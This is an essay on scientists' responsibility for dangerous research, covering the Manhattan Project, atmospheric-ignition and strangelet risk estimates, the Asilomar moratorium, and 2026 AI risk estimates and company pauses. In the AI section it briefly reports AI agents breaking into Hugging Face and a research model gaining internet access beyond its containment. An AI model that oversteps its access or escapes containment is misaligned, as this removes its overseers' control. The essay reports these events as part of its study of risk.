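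The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks the campaign mattered most for the institutions it left behind. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, he describes how physicists' self-censorship gradually became government secrecy and, by 1943, military secrecy. The physicists had expected the secrecy to be temporary, but they lost control of it as well as the bomb, and it later kept most of them from discussing what the bomb was for.

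### Who persuaded the government?

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted by Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. The letter led Roosevelt to set up a uranium committee under Lyman Briggs, the head of a government standards laboratory, but the committee paid only for modest experiments. Popular accounts begin the Manhattan Project with this letter. Wellerstein doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed much without it, since other parts of the government were already taking an interest.

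In 1941 a British committee, code-named MAUD, concluded that a uranium bomb was practical and sent its report to Briggs, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He won over the physicist Ernest Lawrence and others, and the case for a bomb reached Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research. Ord lists Bush among those who held the project back, while Wellerstein considers him probably the most important person in getting it started. Both can be right, because Bush was sceptical until the British findings convinced him and then used his authority to push the project through.

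The scientists won this commitment partly because they underestimated the cost. The MAUD report estimated that a plant that could make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, and Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times that. In late 1942 Bush expected the whole project to cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final bill. It's hard to know whether Roosevelt would have refused if he had known the true cost, but Bush would have had more trouble persuading him.

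When Bush brought Roosevelt the British findings in October 1941, he mentioned that scientists in Britain also advised on policy. Roosevelt decided that American scientists would not, and gave nuclear policy to a small group of senior officials. Bush then told the physicists to help make the bomb and not to discuss what to do with it. Ord considers this a serious mistake, because the scientists had thought about the consequences longer than the politicians had.

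### The size of the project

The programme spent about $15 million in its first three years and more than a hundred times as much in the next three. Ord puts the total at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. At its peak in 1944, it took 0.4% of American national income. That was still only about nine days of the country's war spending.

In June 1944 the project employed around 125,000 people, and some 500,000 worked on it in total. Few of them were scientists, and most did not know what they were making. About 60% of the money went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where vast plants separated uranium-235, and 20% went to Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium. Oppenheimer's laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, received 4%.

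The project needed the scientists more than these salary figures suggest. Leading physicists were harder to replace than builders because nobody could train more of them in time. Ord cites an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, but if a few dozen of the best had refused together in 1943, they could probably have delayed the bomb considerably. They did not want to, because they feared that Germany would build one first.

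### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team for that reason. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was shocked, but he stayed another nine months. He left just before Christmas, after learning that the Germans had given up their attempt to build a bomb.

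Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, warns that the common story that Rotblat left for purely ethical reasons is too simple. Rotblat was also anxious about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland, and security officers had compiled a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He did not publish his ethical explanation until 1985. When he left, he agreed not to discuss his reasons with his colleagues, so his departure could not influence them, and the work continued.

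In a later interview for the National Security Archive, Rotblat tried to explain why the others stayed. He said the aim gradually changed from deterring Hitler to using the bomb to end the war quickly. Each year's reason for continuing seemed good enough at the time. Someone who had joined to deter Germany never had to decide, at any one point, to build a weapon for use against Japan.

### The advice of June 1945

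Germany surrendered in May 1945. That month the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, convened the Interim Committee to advise President Harry Truman on the bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the committee included Bush and the future Secretary of State, James Byrnes, and took advice from a scientific panel of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton. By 1 June the committee had recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

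The chemist and physicist James Franck had joined the project's Chicago laboratory on condition that he could put his views on the bomb's use to senior officials. In *The Franck Report* (11 June 1945), he, Szilard and five colleagues argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly, because other countries knew the basic science and would find uranium. They therefore expected an arms race to begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

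Franck and colleagues proposed showing the bomb to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They thought a surprise attack would make it hard for the United States to persuade anyone that it wanted such weapons abolished. They argued that even if no treaty was possible, the country should delay revealing the bomb, because that would delay the arms race and lengthen the American lead.

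Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was away. Compton had attached a note to it criticising the committee for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. According to the Nuclear Museum, it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw the report.

The scientific panel gave its own advice on 16 June over Oppenheimer's signature. *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945) reported that scientists disagreed, but that the panel could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The panel added that scientists had no special competence in solving political or military problems. That would have been a good reason to give no view at all, so it is odd that the same document recommended using the bomb on Japan.

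Compton and colleagues had also recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and asking how they might cooperate. On 21 June the Interim Committee endorsed direct use, the part of the panel's advice that supported existing plans. It diluted the recommendation to inform other countries, which would have changed those plans. According to OSTI, the committee agreed only that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon when he met the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, at Potsdam. Truman did so in a sentence or two and did not say that it was atomic.

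Bohr had already failed with a bolder version of that second idea. In 1944 he urged Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it. Roosevelt seemed sympathetic but Churchill was hostile, and that September the two leaders agreed to keep the secret and have Bohr watched. Ord notes that they would have lost little by telling Stalin, since Soviet spies were already reporting on the project.

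### Szilard's petition

Szilard tried to bypass the committee. In March 1945 he had asked Einstein to help him get an appointment with Roosevelt, as CERN Courier describes, but Roosevelt died in April. Szilard then saw Byrnes, who told him that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender in detail and Japan had rejected them. Even then, they wanted him to consider his moral responsibilities before deciding. The signatories accepted that the country might be forced to use the bomb, though people often remember the petition as a demand never to use it.

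Szilard had sent an earlier version to Los Alamos with a cover letter dated 4 July, in which he argued that scientists who kept silent would have less excuse than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. Teller later said that Oppenheimer talked him out of circulating the petition there. The final version went up through the army, and Groves held it until August. According to the museum page *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before Hiroshima. Officials later drew up lists that marked each signatory as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date their job had ended.

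A poll suggests that the signatories were not alone. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported that only 23 of 150 voters (15%) wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. Ptak adds that 46% chose a demonstration in Japan and 26% one in the United States. But the ballot called the option in Japan a "military demonstration", which could mean an explosion over empty land or an attack on a base. Compton later counted those votes as support for military use.

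The scientists had influence mainly because the army needed them to finish the bomb. That need had passed by the date of the petition, 17 July, the day after the successful test in New Mexico. Truman may also have played a smaller part than people assume, since Groves later described Truman's decision as one of not interfering with existing plans.

### The hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer was now famous, and officials consulted him constantly. In October 1945 he told Truman that he felt he had blood on his hands. In Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023), Truman calls him a crybaby as he leaves the room. The best evidence for the insult is a letter Truman wrote in 1946. Whether or not Truman said it at the meeting, the remark about blood did not help Oppenheimer's case for international control, which he developed in 1946 while helping to write *A Report on the International Control of Atomic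 Energy*.

From 1947 Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers who advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Teller and others called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion would set off the fusion of light atoms. Such a weapon could be hundreds or thousands of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

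The committee met at the end of October. All eight members present advised against an all-out effort, although their report gave the weapon a better than even chance of working within five years. Oppenheimer and five others wrote that it "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never build it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who called it "an evil thing considered in any light", instead wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build one.

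Oppenheimer and his colleagues objected to a weapon with no upper limit on its power, which they thought would be useful mainly for destroying cities. They did not oppose nuclear weapons in general, though viewers of Nolan's film could easily conclude that Oppenheimer did. The same report recommended making more fission bombs and developing smaller ones for use on the battlefield.

Three of the five Atomic Energy commissioners also opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Truman referred the question to three senior officials, and on 31 January 1950 they met him for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, heard that they could, and decided to go ahead. Congress and the military had been pressing for it, and the public already knew about the debate. The committee members did not resign or protest in public, and Oppenheimer later testified that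 the Secretary of State had asked them not to.

American restraint might not have stopped the Soviet Union from building a hydrogen bomb. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. But Truman never tested this, and Fermi and Rabi had pointed out that existing fission bombs would be enough to retaliate if another country broke a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb.

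### What "technically sweet" meant

In 1949 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a promising design, and Oppenheimer stopped opposing the project. The first full test, in November 1952, released about 700 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb.

At his security hearing in April 1954, Oppenheimer explained why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. He said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He was answering a question about the hydrogen bomb, but people often quote the remark as his account of building the atomic bomb, and he did add that it had been the same with that weapon. He testified that the 1949 hydrogen bomb design had been so poor that one could also argue against wanting the weapon, whereas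 the 1951 design was so sweet "that you could not argue about that".

His statement is disturbing because the committee's moral objection in 1949, that the weapon might be used for genocide, still applied once the weapon became easier to build. A workable design also made a Soviet bomb more likely, which was a real reason to reconsider, but he stressed the quality of the physics. This suggests that the committee's moral case had depended partly on the weapon being unattractive to engineers.

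### The loss of his clearance

The hearing was about whether Oppenheimer could keep his security clearance. The film presents it largely as the revenge of Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, whom Oppenheimer had once humiliated. Strauss did hold a grudge, and he received FBI reports on Oppenheimer's private conversations with his lawyers. Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better.

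But Oppenheimer also damaged his own case. In 1943 he had told security officers a false story about how a friend had approached him on behalf of Soviet contacts, and at the hearing he admitted making it up. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the result by four to one on 29 June. The majority said they relied on his character and associations, not his advice about the hydrogen bomb. This is hard to accept entirely, because the original charges had included that advice. In 2022 the US Secretary of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

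The decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance took away less of his influence than it might seem. He had left the advisory committee in 1952, and his consulting contract was due to expire the day after the commission voted. The decision probably had a greater effect on other scientists, who saw what could happen to an adviser who gave unwelcome advice.

Some of the best-known moments in Oppenheimer's story are invented or doubtful. Nolan invented the conversation at the end of his film in which Oppenheimer tells Einstein that they may have started a chain reaction that would destroy the world. The scene alludes to an earlier fear that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists' Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* repeats the claim that Oppenheimer recited "Now I am become death" after the first test. But he only said later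 that the line had come to mind. His brother, who was with him, remembered him saying that it had worked.

### Were the scientists replaceable?

According to one reading, individual scientists hardly mattered once the state had committed itself. The work continued after Rotblat left. The president never saw the petition, and he overruled the committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb. Wellerstein says that serious historians put more weight on institutions than on heroic individuals. The Manhattan Project also pursued several ways of separating uranium and two kinds of bomb in parallel, so that the failure of any one idea or person would not stop it.

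Ord's account supports a different reading, that a few people changed the timing by a year or more. Briggs held up the British report for months, and Oliphant got it moving again. Ord thinks the implosion design used in the Nagasaki bomb would probably not have been ready in time without three particular experts. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British team, passed the design to the Soviet Union, and Ord cites estimates that spying as a whole saved the Soviets one or two years. If the American bomb had come a year later, in August 1946, the war with Japan would almost certainly have been over.

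Ord admits that his list favours people whose actions happened to have large and visible effects, so it cannot show how much influence an ordinary concerned scientist could expect. He judges that the scientists had real foresight and some successes in steering events, but that their efforts were "not obviously creating good effects overall".

Grace's assessment of Szilard is similarly mixed. According to MIRI's summary, Szilard correctly predicted the chain reaction, the bomb's power and its importance in a war with Germany. His secret patent achieved nothing. His campaign for secrecy probably slowed the German project on balance, but this may have made little difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. He and Einstein alerted Roosevelt, though the resulting committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American project.

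After 1941, the individuals who changed the outcome mostly did so by speeding up the American or Soviet bomb. Bohr, Franck, Szilard and Oppenheimer all tried at some point to restrain the use or development of nuclear weapons, but the government overruled or ignored them. Restraint was harder to achieve because it required changing what officials wanted, while Oliphant only had to convince a few officials who already wanted to win the war. The main exception is Szilard's success with secrecy, which he achieved before the project had a serious budget, by persuading colleagues who controlled their own results.

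### The "Oppenheimer moment"

While promoting his film *Oppenheimer* in 2023, Christopher Nolan said that leading AI researchers described the present as their "Oppenheimer moment". Project Ploughshares takes this as a sign that the researchers accept some responsibility for how people use their work. But the phrase could refer to several moments. Oppenheimer agreed to build a weapon in 1942, advised on its use in 1945 and opposed a larger one in 1949, and each decision suggests a different course of action. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, used the phrase to argue that Americans should build AI weapons before their rivals do. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, complained that the film would not inspire children to become physicists.

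In *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) told an audience that included many AI workers about someone senior at an AI company who put the chance of human extinction from AI at about 50%. Asked why they still worked there, this person mentioned having a nice house and car in the meantime. Nielsen thinks people who fear AI and build it anyway are in a position like that of the Manhattan Project's scientists. Those scientists had a better reason than the person in his story, though, because they faced the threat of Hitler.

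Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize, used to answer questions about dangerous research by citing Oppenheimer's remark about pursuing technically sweet work. Y Cooper, a mathematician who studies AI, responds in Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* that not all scientists behave that way. Cooper cites Lise Meitner, who had helped to explain fission but refused to work on the bomb, and Rotblat, who went into medical physics and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his campaign against nuclear weapons. An opinion article published by Common Dreams in late 2026 similarly argues that the Manhattan Project shows how much influence, and therefore responsibility, scientists have.

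Rotblat is the better model for someone deciding what they can honestly take part in, but his example is discouraging for anyone hoping to stop a technology, because his departure had no visible effect on the bomb. Cooper's most hopeful case involved many people acting together. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and the company let the contract lapse. The employees kept control of their own work, but they couldn't stop the Pentagon from continuing the project with other companies, including Palantir.

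Rotblat's departure might have achieved more if he had been free to explain it to the colleagues who shared his reasons for joining. AI researchers who resign can usually speak in public, but an employer can make doing so expensive. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under which they risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

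## What have scientists done when they feared their own work could end the world?

Rotblat and Szilard feared what governments would do with a bomb that worked as planned. A few scientists have instead feared that an experiment would run out of control and kill everyone on Earth. They can't safely test for that danger by running the experiment, so someone has to judge beforehand how likely the catastrophe is and whether the risk is small enough to accept. Atomic physicists made that judgment in secret in 1942, biologists in front of reporters in 1975, and particle physicists in 1999 after a letter to a magazine.

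### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists were meeting in Berkeley to discuss bomb designs when Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could ignite the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. Teller wondered whether this energy would heat the surrounding air enough to make its nitrogen fuse too, in which case the reaction would spread around the world.

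Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes an interview with Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Bethe recalled that when Teller suggested an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, Oppenheimer called it a "terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe did the calculations and found ignition incredibly unlikely. Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he came back.

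A fusion reaction in the air could spread only if it produced energy faster than the air lost it. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons give it off as X-rays. Air lets these X-rays through, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. The Sun keeps burning because radiation takes so long to get out of it, as Bethe (1946) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but radiation would escape quickly from a small patch of hot air.

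Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They divided the energy lost by the energy gained to get a safety factor; if it is above 1, the reaction dies out. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, quotes their "disquieting" finding that the factor falls as the air gets hotter, to only about 1.6 at just over 10 million electronvolts (more than 100 billion degrees). No bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much. Bethe estimated that the air around an exploding bomb would be at roughly a million degrees.

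Some of this evidence came after the first bomb test, in July 1945. The report is dated August 1946, and according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion rates only in the 1950s. The physicists, who were not told directly why anyone wanted the measurements, found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the report had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke think nobody could have ruled out ignition completely without such measurements. Bethe told Horgan that he had been certain ignition would not happen, and that during the test he worried only about whether the bomb's neutron source would work.

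Ord thinks such certainty should allow for human error. In 1954 the Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release as much energy as five million tons of TNT. It released three times as much, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Since they made that mistake after years of work, Ord doubts anyone could have put the chance of a serious mistake about ignition below 1%.

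The size of a mistake matters as well as its likelihood. A threefold error would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, but it would not have closed the gap between one million and 100 billion degrees. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) reported a later check in which the Livermore weapons laboratory simulated a 375-megaton explosion with nitrogen that fused far more readily than it really does. The burning still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy.

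### Three in a million

The best-known estimate of this risk comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her account, in which Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Buck added that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

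Bethe replied in 1976 that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He later told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no basis in the 1946 report for deriving a probability. When Kent asked Bethe about the number through a colleague, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". But Compton lived for three years after the article appeared and apparently never corrected it. His figure is worthless as an estimate of the risk, but it probably shows roughly how much risk he thought he could accept.

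One way to judge his limit is to multiply the probability by the number of people who would die. The world had about 2.3 billion people in 1945, and three millionths of that is 6,900. This is the expected number of deaths, or the average if the gamble could be repeated many times. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity, yet his limit allowed a small risk of ending it. In a war that was killing millions a year, 6,900 expected deaths may have seemed acceptable, at least to someone who ignored future generations.

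A handful of scientists and officials accepted the risk for everyone without giving the rest of the world a say, and Ord questions whether one country had the right to do so. Wartime secrecy ruled out ordinary scientific review, but he suggests the project could still have asked a second team to work on the problem independently, or appointed critics to make the best case for stopping.

Stopping would not have removed the danger entirely, because Germany was studying fission too. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer about whether a chain reaction could be controlled.

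### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA, but they had no equation that could settle whether this was dangerous. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, colleagues who feared that the altered bacteria might escape from the laboratory persuaded him to stop.

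In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Berg, asked biologists to observe a moratorium on certain kinds of recombinant DNA experiments, an agreed temporary halt while people assessed the risks. Biologists disagreed about whether they needed the moratorium, but they observed it.

In February 1975 around 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to lift the moratorium. The organisers invited 12 journalists, possibly because they feared accusations of a cover-up so soon after the Watergate scandal. But scientists also set the agenda, and they left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

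The scientists at Asilomar sorted experiments by how dangerous they seemed and matched each kind with precautions, but nobody named an acceptable probability of disaster. Ordinary laboratory hygiene was enough for the safest experiments, while riskier ones required sealed rooms or bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists ruled out a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, then made similar guidelines a condition of its grants.

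No epidemic followed, and over the next decades the NIH relaxed many of the rules. AI Impacts quotes Berg as saying in 2015 that the committee's members had privately expected little or no risk, but that nobody could say it was zero. In 2007 he said they had overestimated the risks, but that caution had been sensible because they had no data. That is a fair defence of the moratorium, which lasted only about seven months and did not restrict most of biology, but a weaker defence of the rules that followed, which slowed some laboratories for years.

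### The collider and the Moon

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, might create a black hole. The collider was about to smash gold nuclei together at very high energies. In a published reply, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned another hypothetical danger, a tiny particle called a strangelet. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains the fear that a strangelet would convert any ordinary matter it touched into more "strange matter" and, after many years, consume the planet.

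Only a negatively charged strangelet would be dangerous. It would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again and then attract another nucleus. A positively charged strangelet would surround itself with electrons, like an ordinary atom, and stop growing.

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to assess the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* argued mainly from theory. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, even very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, it would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make it. The physicists thought each condition unlikely.

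They also looked for places where similar collisions had already happened naturally. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon for about five billion years. The Moon has no air to stop them, so they can hit the iron in its soil. If these collisions produced dangerous strangelets, the Moon would have turned into strange matter long ago. The Earth's survival would be weaker evidence, partly because nobody would be here to report its destruction.

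The most reassuring version of their calculation starts with about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon, at energies that older accelerators could reach. They counted only one in a million of these, because a strangelet created there would be moving fast and would usually break up before it came to rest. That leaves 10²² collisions without a disaster, which suggests that the chance of disaster per collision is below about one in 10²². The collider would produce some 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the total chance comes out below 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or two in 100 billion.

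The limit becomes much weaker if the cosmic rays have to resemble the collider's beams more closely. For gold nuclei striking iron at the lower energy, the limit is two in a million. For iron nuclei at the collider's energy, it is one in 100,000. Gold nuclei at the collider's energy are so rare in cosmic rays that the calculation gives a limit of 1, which rules out nothing.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) considered a case in which the Moon's survival would not show that colliders are safe. If strangelets form only at rest relative to the collision, those made by cosmic rays hitting the Moon would move too fast to survive, but those made by a collider's head-on beams could be slow enough. Dar and colleagues therefore looked at cosmic rays that collide with one another in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would fall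 into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so the chance of a collision producing a dangerous strangelet must be below one in 10¹⁹. Over the collider's life, the total chance is less than two in 100 million, which Dar and colleagues called "a safe and stringent upper bound".

This argument also has a gap, because strangelets might last long enough to start consuming the Earth but decay long before they became part of a star. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no purely observational limit was completely satisfactory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that such gaps do not affect the theoretical case against strangelets.

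### How small is small enough?

Kent's main complaint was about what the physicists had called safe. About six billion people were alive in 1999, so a chance of two in 100 million amounts to 120 expected deaths. He pointed out that the government would never have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The same arithmetic can be applied to the other figures:

| Figure | Probability | Population | Expected deaths |
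|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit | 3 in a million | 2.3 billion | 6,900 |
| Supernovae | 2 in 100 million | 6 billion | 120 |
| Moon, iron at lower energy | 2 in 100 billion | 6 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon, gold at lower energy | 2 in a million | 6 billion | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron at collider energy | 1 in 100,000 | 6 billion | 60,000 |

The collider figures are upper limits, not forecasts. As Kent stressed, the expected number of deaths is zero if current theory is right. But he argued that a limit can reassure people on its own only if they would accept a risk that high.

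Some of the reassurances were mistaken. Dar and colleagues wrote that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and a limit of two in 100 million per run allows one expected catastrophe over that time. The first version of the Brookhaven paper described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the committee dropped the phrase and declined to say what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the government had approved the collider partly because of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to get approval again.

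Kent based a better limit on British rules for nuclear waste, which allowed at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Killing everyone would be roughly a billion times worse, so the acceptable chance should be a billion times smaller, or one in 10¹⁵ a year. He then counted future generations. If ten billion people were alive at any time and each lived for a century, there would be 10¹⁷ lives over the next billion years. That is ten million times the present population, which lowers the limit to one in 10²² a year.

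Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN physicists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. Others at CERN and Brookhaven considered accepting any risk smaller than the chance of a giant asteroid wiping out humanity, which Kent put at about one in a billion a year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

The complaint that no experiment could meet Kent's standard is harder to answer. He thought that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have considerably lowered the upper limits on collider risk. But no argument could establish a risk as low as one in 10²², because the chance of a mistake in the argument is far larger. His proposals about procedure don't depend on that number. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk before a machine was finished and ready to start,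 and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

### What AI researchers said in September 2026

AI researchers have much higher estimates of the danger and no agreed way to calculate it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic to speak about his concerns. According to Nautilus, he wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other researchers then posted their own views.

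Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that everyone dies as a result of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at about 50%.

Hubinger's estimate was a minimum for the next ten years, but Irving gave no date by which people would die. He said only that the risk came mostly from actions "in the next few to 10 years". He also did not expect his estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before humanity either survived the danger or failed to.

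Both figures are personal judgements. A physicist who doubted the ignition report could check how fast hot air loses energy, and one who doubted the Moon argument could count the cosmic rays again. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no theory of intelligence as solid as nuclear physics, and no experience of a system more capable than all humans. If Hubinger and Irving disagree, neither has a calculation the other can check. We also can't infer from the posts what a typical researcher believes, because the people who replied to support Coxon were not a random sample. In an earlier survey that AI Impacts cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% to 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

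Even so, these judgements are so far above the older limits that their imprecision is no reason to dismiss them. If Hubinger has overestimated the risk a thousandfold, it is still more than 30 times as high as Compton said he would accept. Very few people have named a limit for AI, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his "might be as high as" 2% if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk of killing everyone amounts to 160 million expected deaths.

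At Brookhaven, the laboratory's experts reassured the public and an outsider objected. Some of the people raising the alarm about AI still work for the companies building it. Coxon says the companies continue because they are in a race and haven't truly taken in what is at stake. Compton was also in a race, against a worse opponent, but by Buck's account there was a point at which he would have stopped.

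### A company's pause and a field's moratorium

OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice in 2026. Axios reported that the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a system for good results) on 18 August, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI described a second, broader pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), saying it had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

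These measures resemble the sealed rooms and weakened bacteria of Asilomar, but the pauses were not a moratorium. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and restart, and its competitors could carry on. Its second pause dealt with a failure to contain a particular model, whereas the biologists stopped a whole class of experiments before anything had gone wrong. They resumed only after meeting to agree on rules, which an outside funder then enforced. An open letter in 2023, whose signatories included the prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, called for a moratorium on the most advanced AI, but none followed.

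Asilomar may be a poor model for a pause in AI development. Molecular biology was a small field in 1974, and most of its leading researchers worked at universities on public money. They could agree among themselves, and the NIH could withhold grants from anyone who broke the rules. Berg himself warned in *Nature* in 2008 that it would be too late for an agreement like Asilomar's once company scientists dominated a field. AI companies depend on investors and customers, whom they could lose to a competitor during a long pause.

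One reply is that the most advanced AI is also a small field. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that only a few companies can do it, whereas a great many laboratories could splice DNA with fairly cheap equipment. Fewer organisations would therefore have to agree, and a government could require them to hold a licence even if it didn't fund them. Public money was not essential in biology either, since most private companies followed the NIH rules even though the rules did not bind them.

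This reply is stronger on the number of organisations than on their motives. Berg and his colleagues paused some experiments for a few months and could work on others in the meantime. An AI company that stopped training new models would hold back its main product, and some of its competitors are in China, where an American licence would have no force. The biologists could end their moratorium because they had found precautions most of them trusted. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, so a moratorium on AI that waited for one would have no obvious end date.

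## Have machines acted against their operators' intentions before?

In four cases from before modern AI, a machine or program did something nobody wanted, and people had between a few minutes and a few days to stop it. These failures were smaller than the feared disasters of a bomb igniting the atmosphere or a strangelet consuming the Moon, but these did happen, so they can show how people cope once they have lost control.

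### A false alarm in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and within minutes it reported four more. An American missile would take only about half an hour to arrive. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he reported a malfunction.

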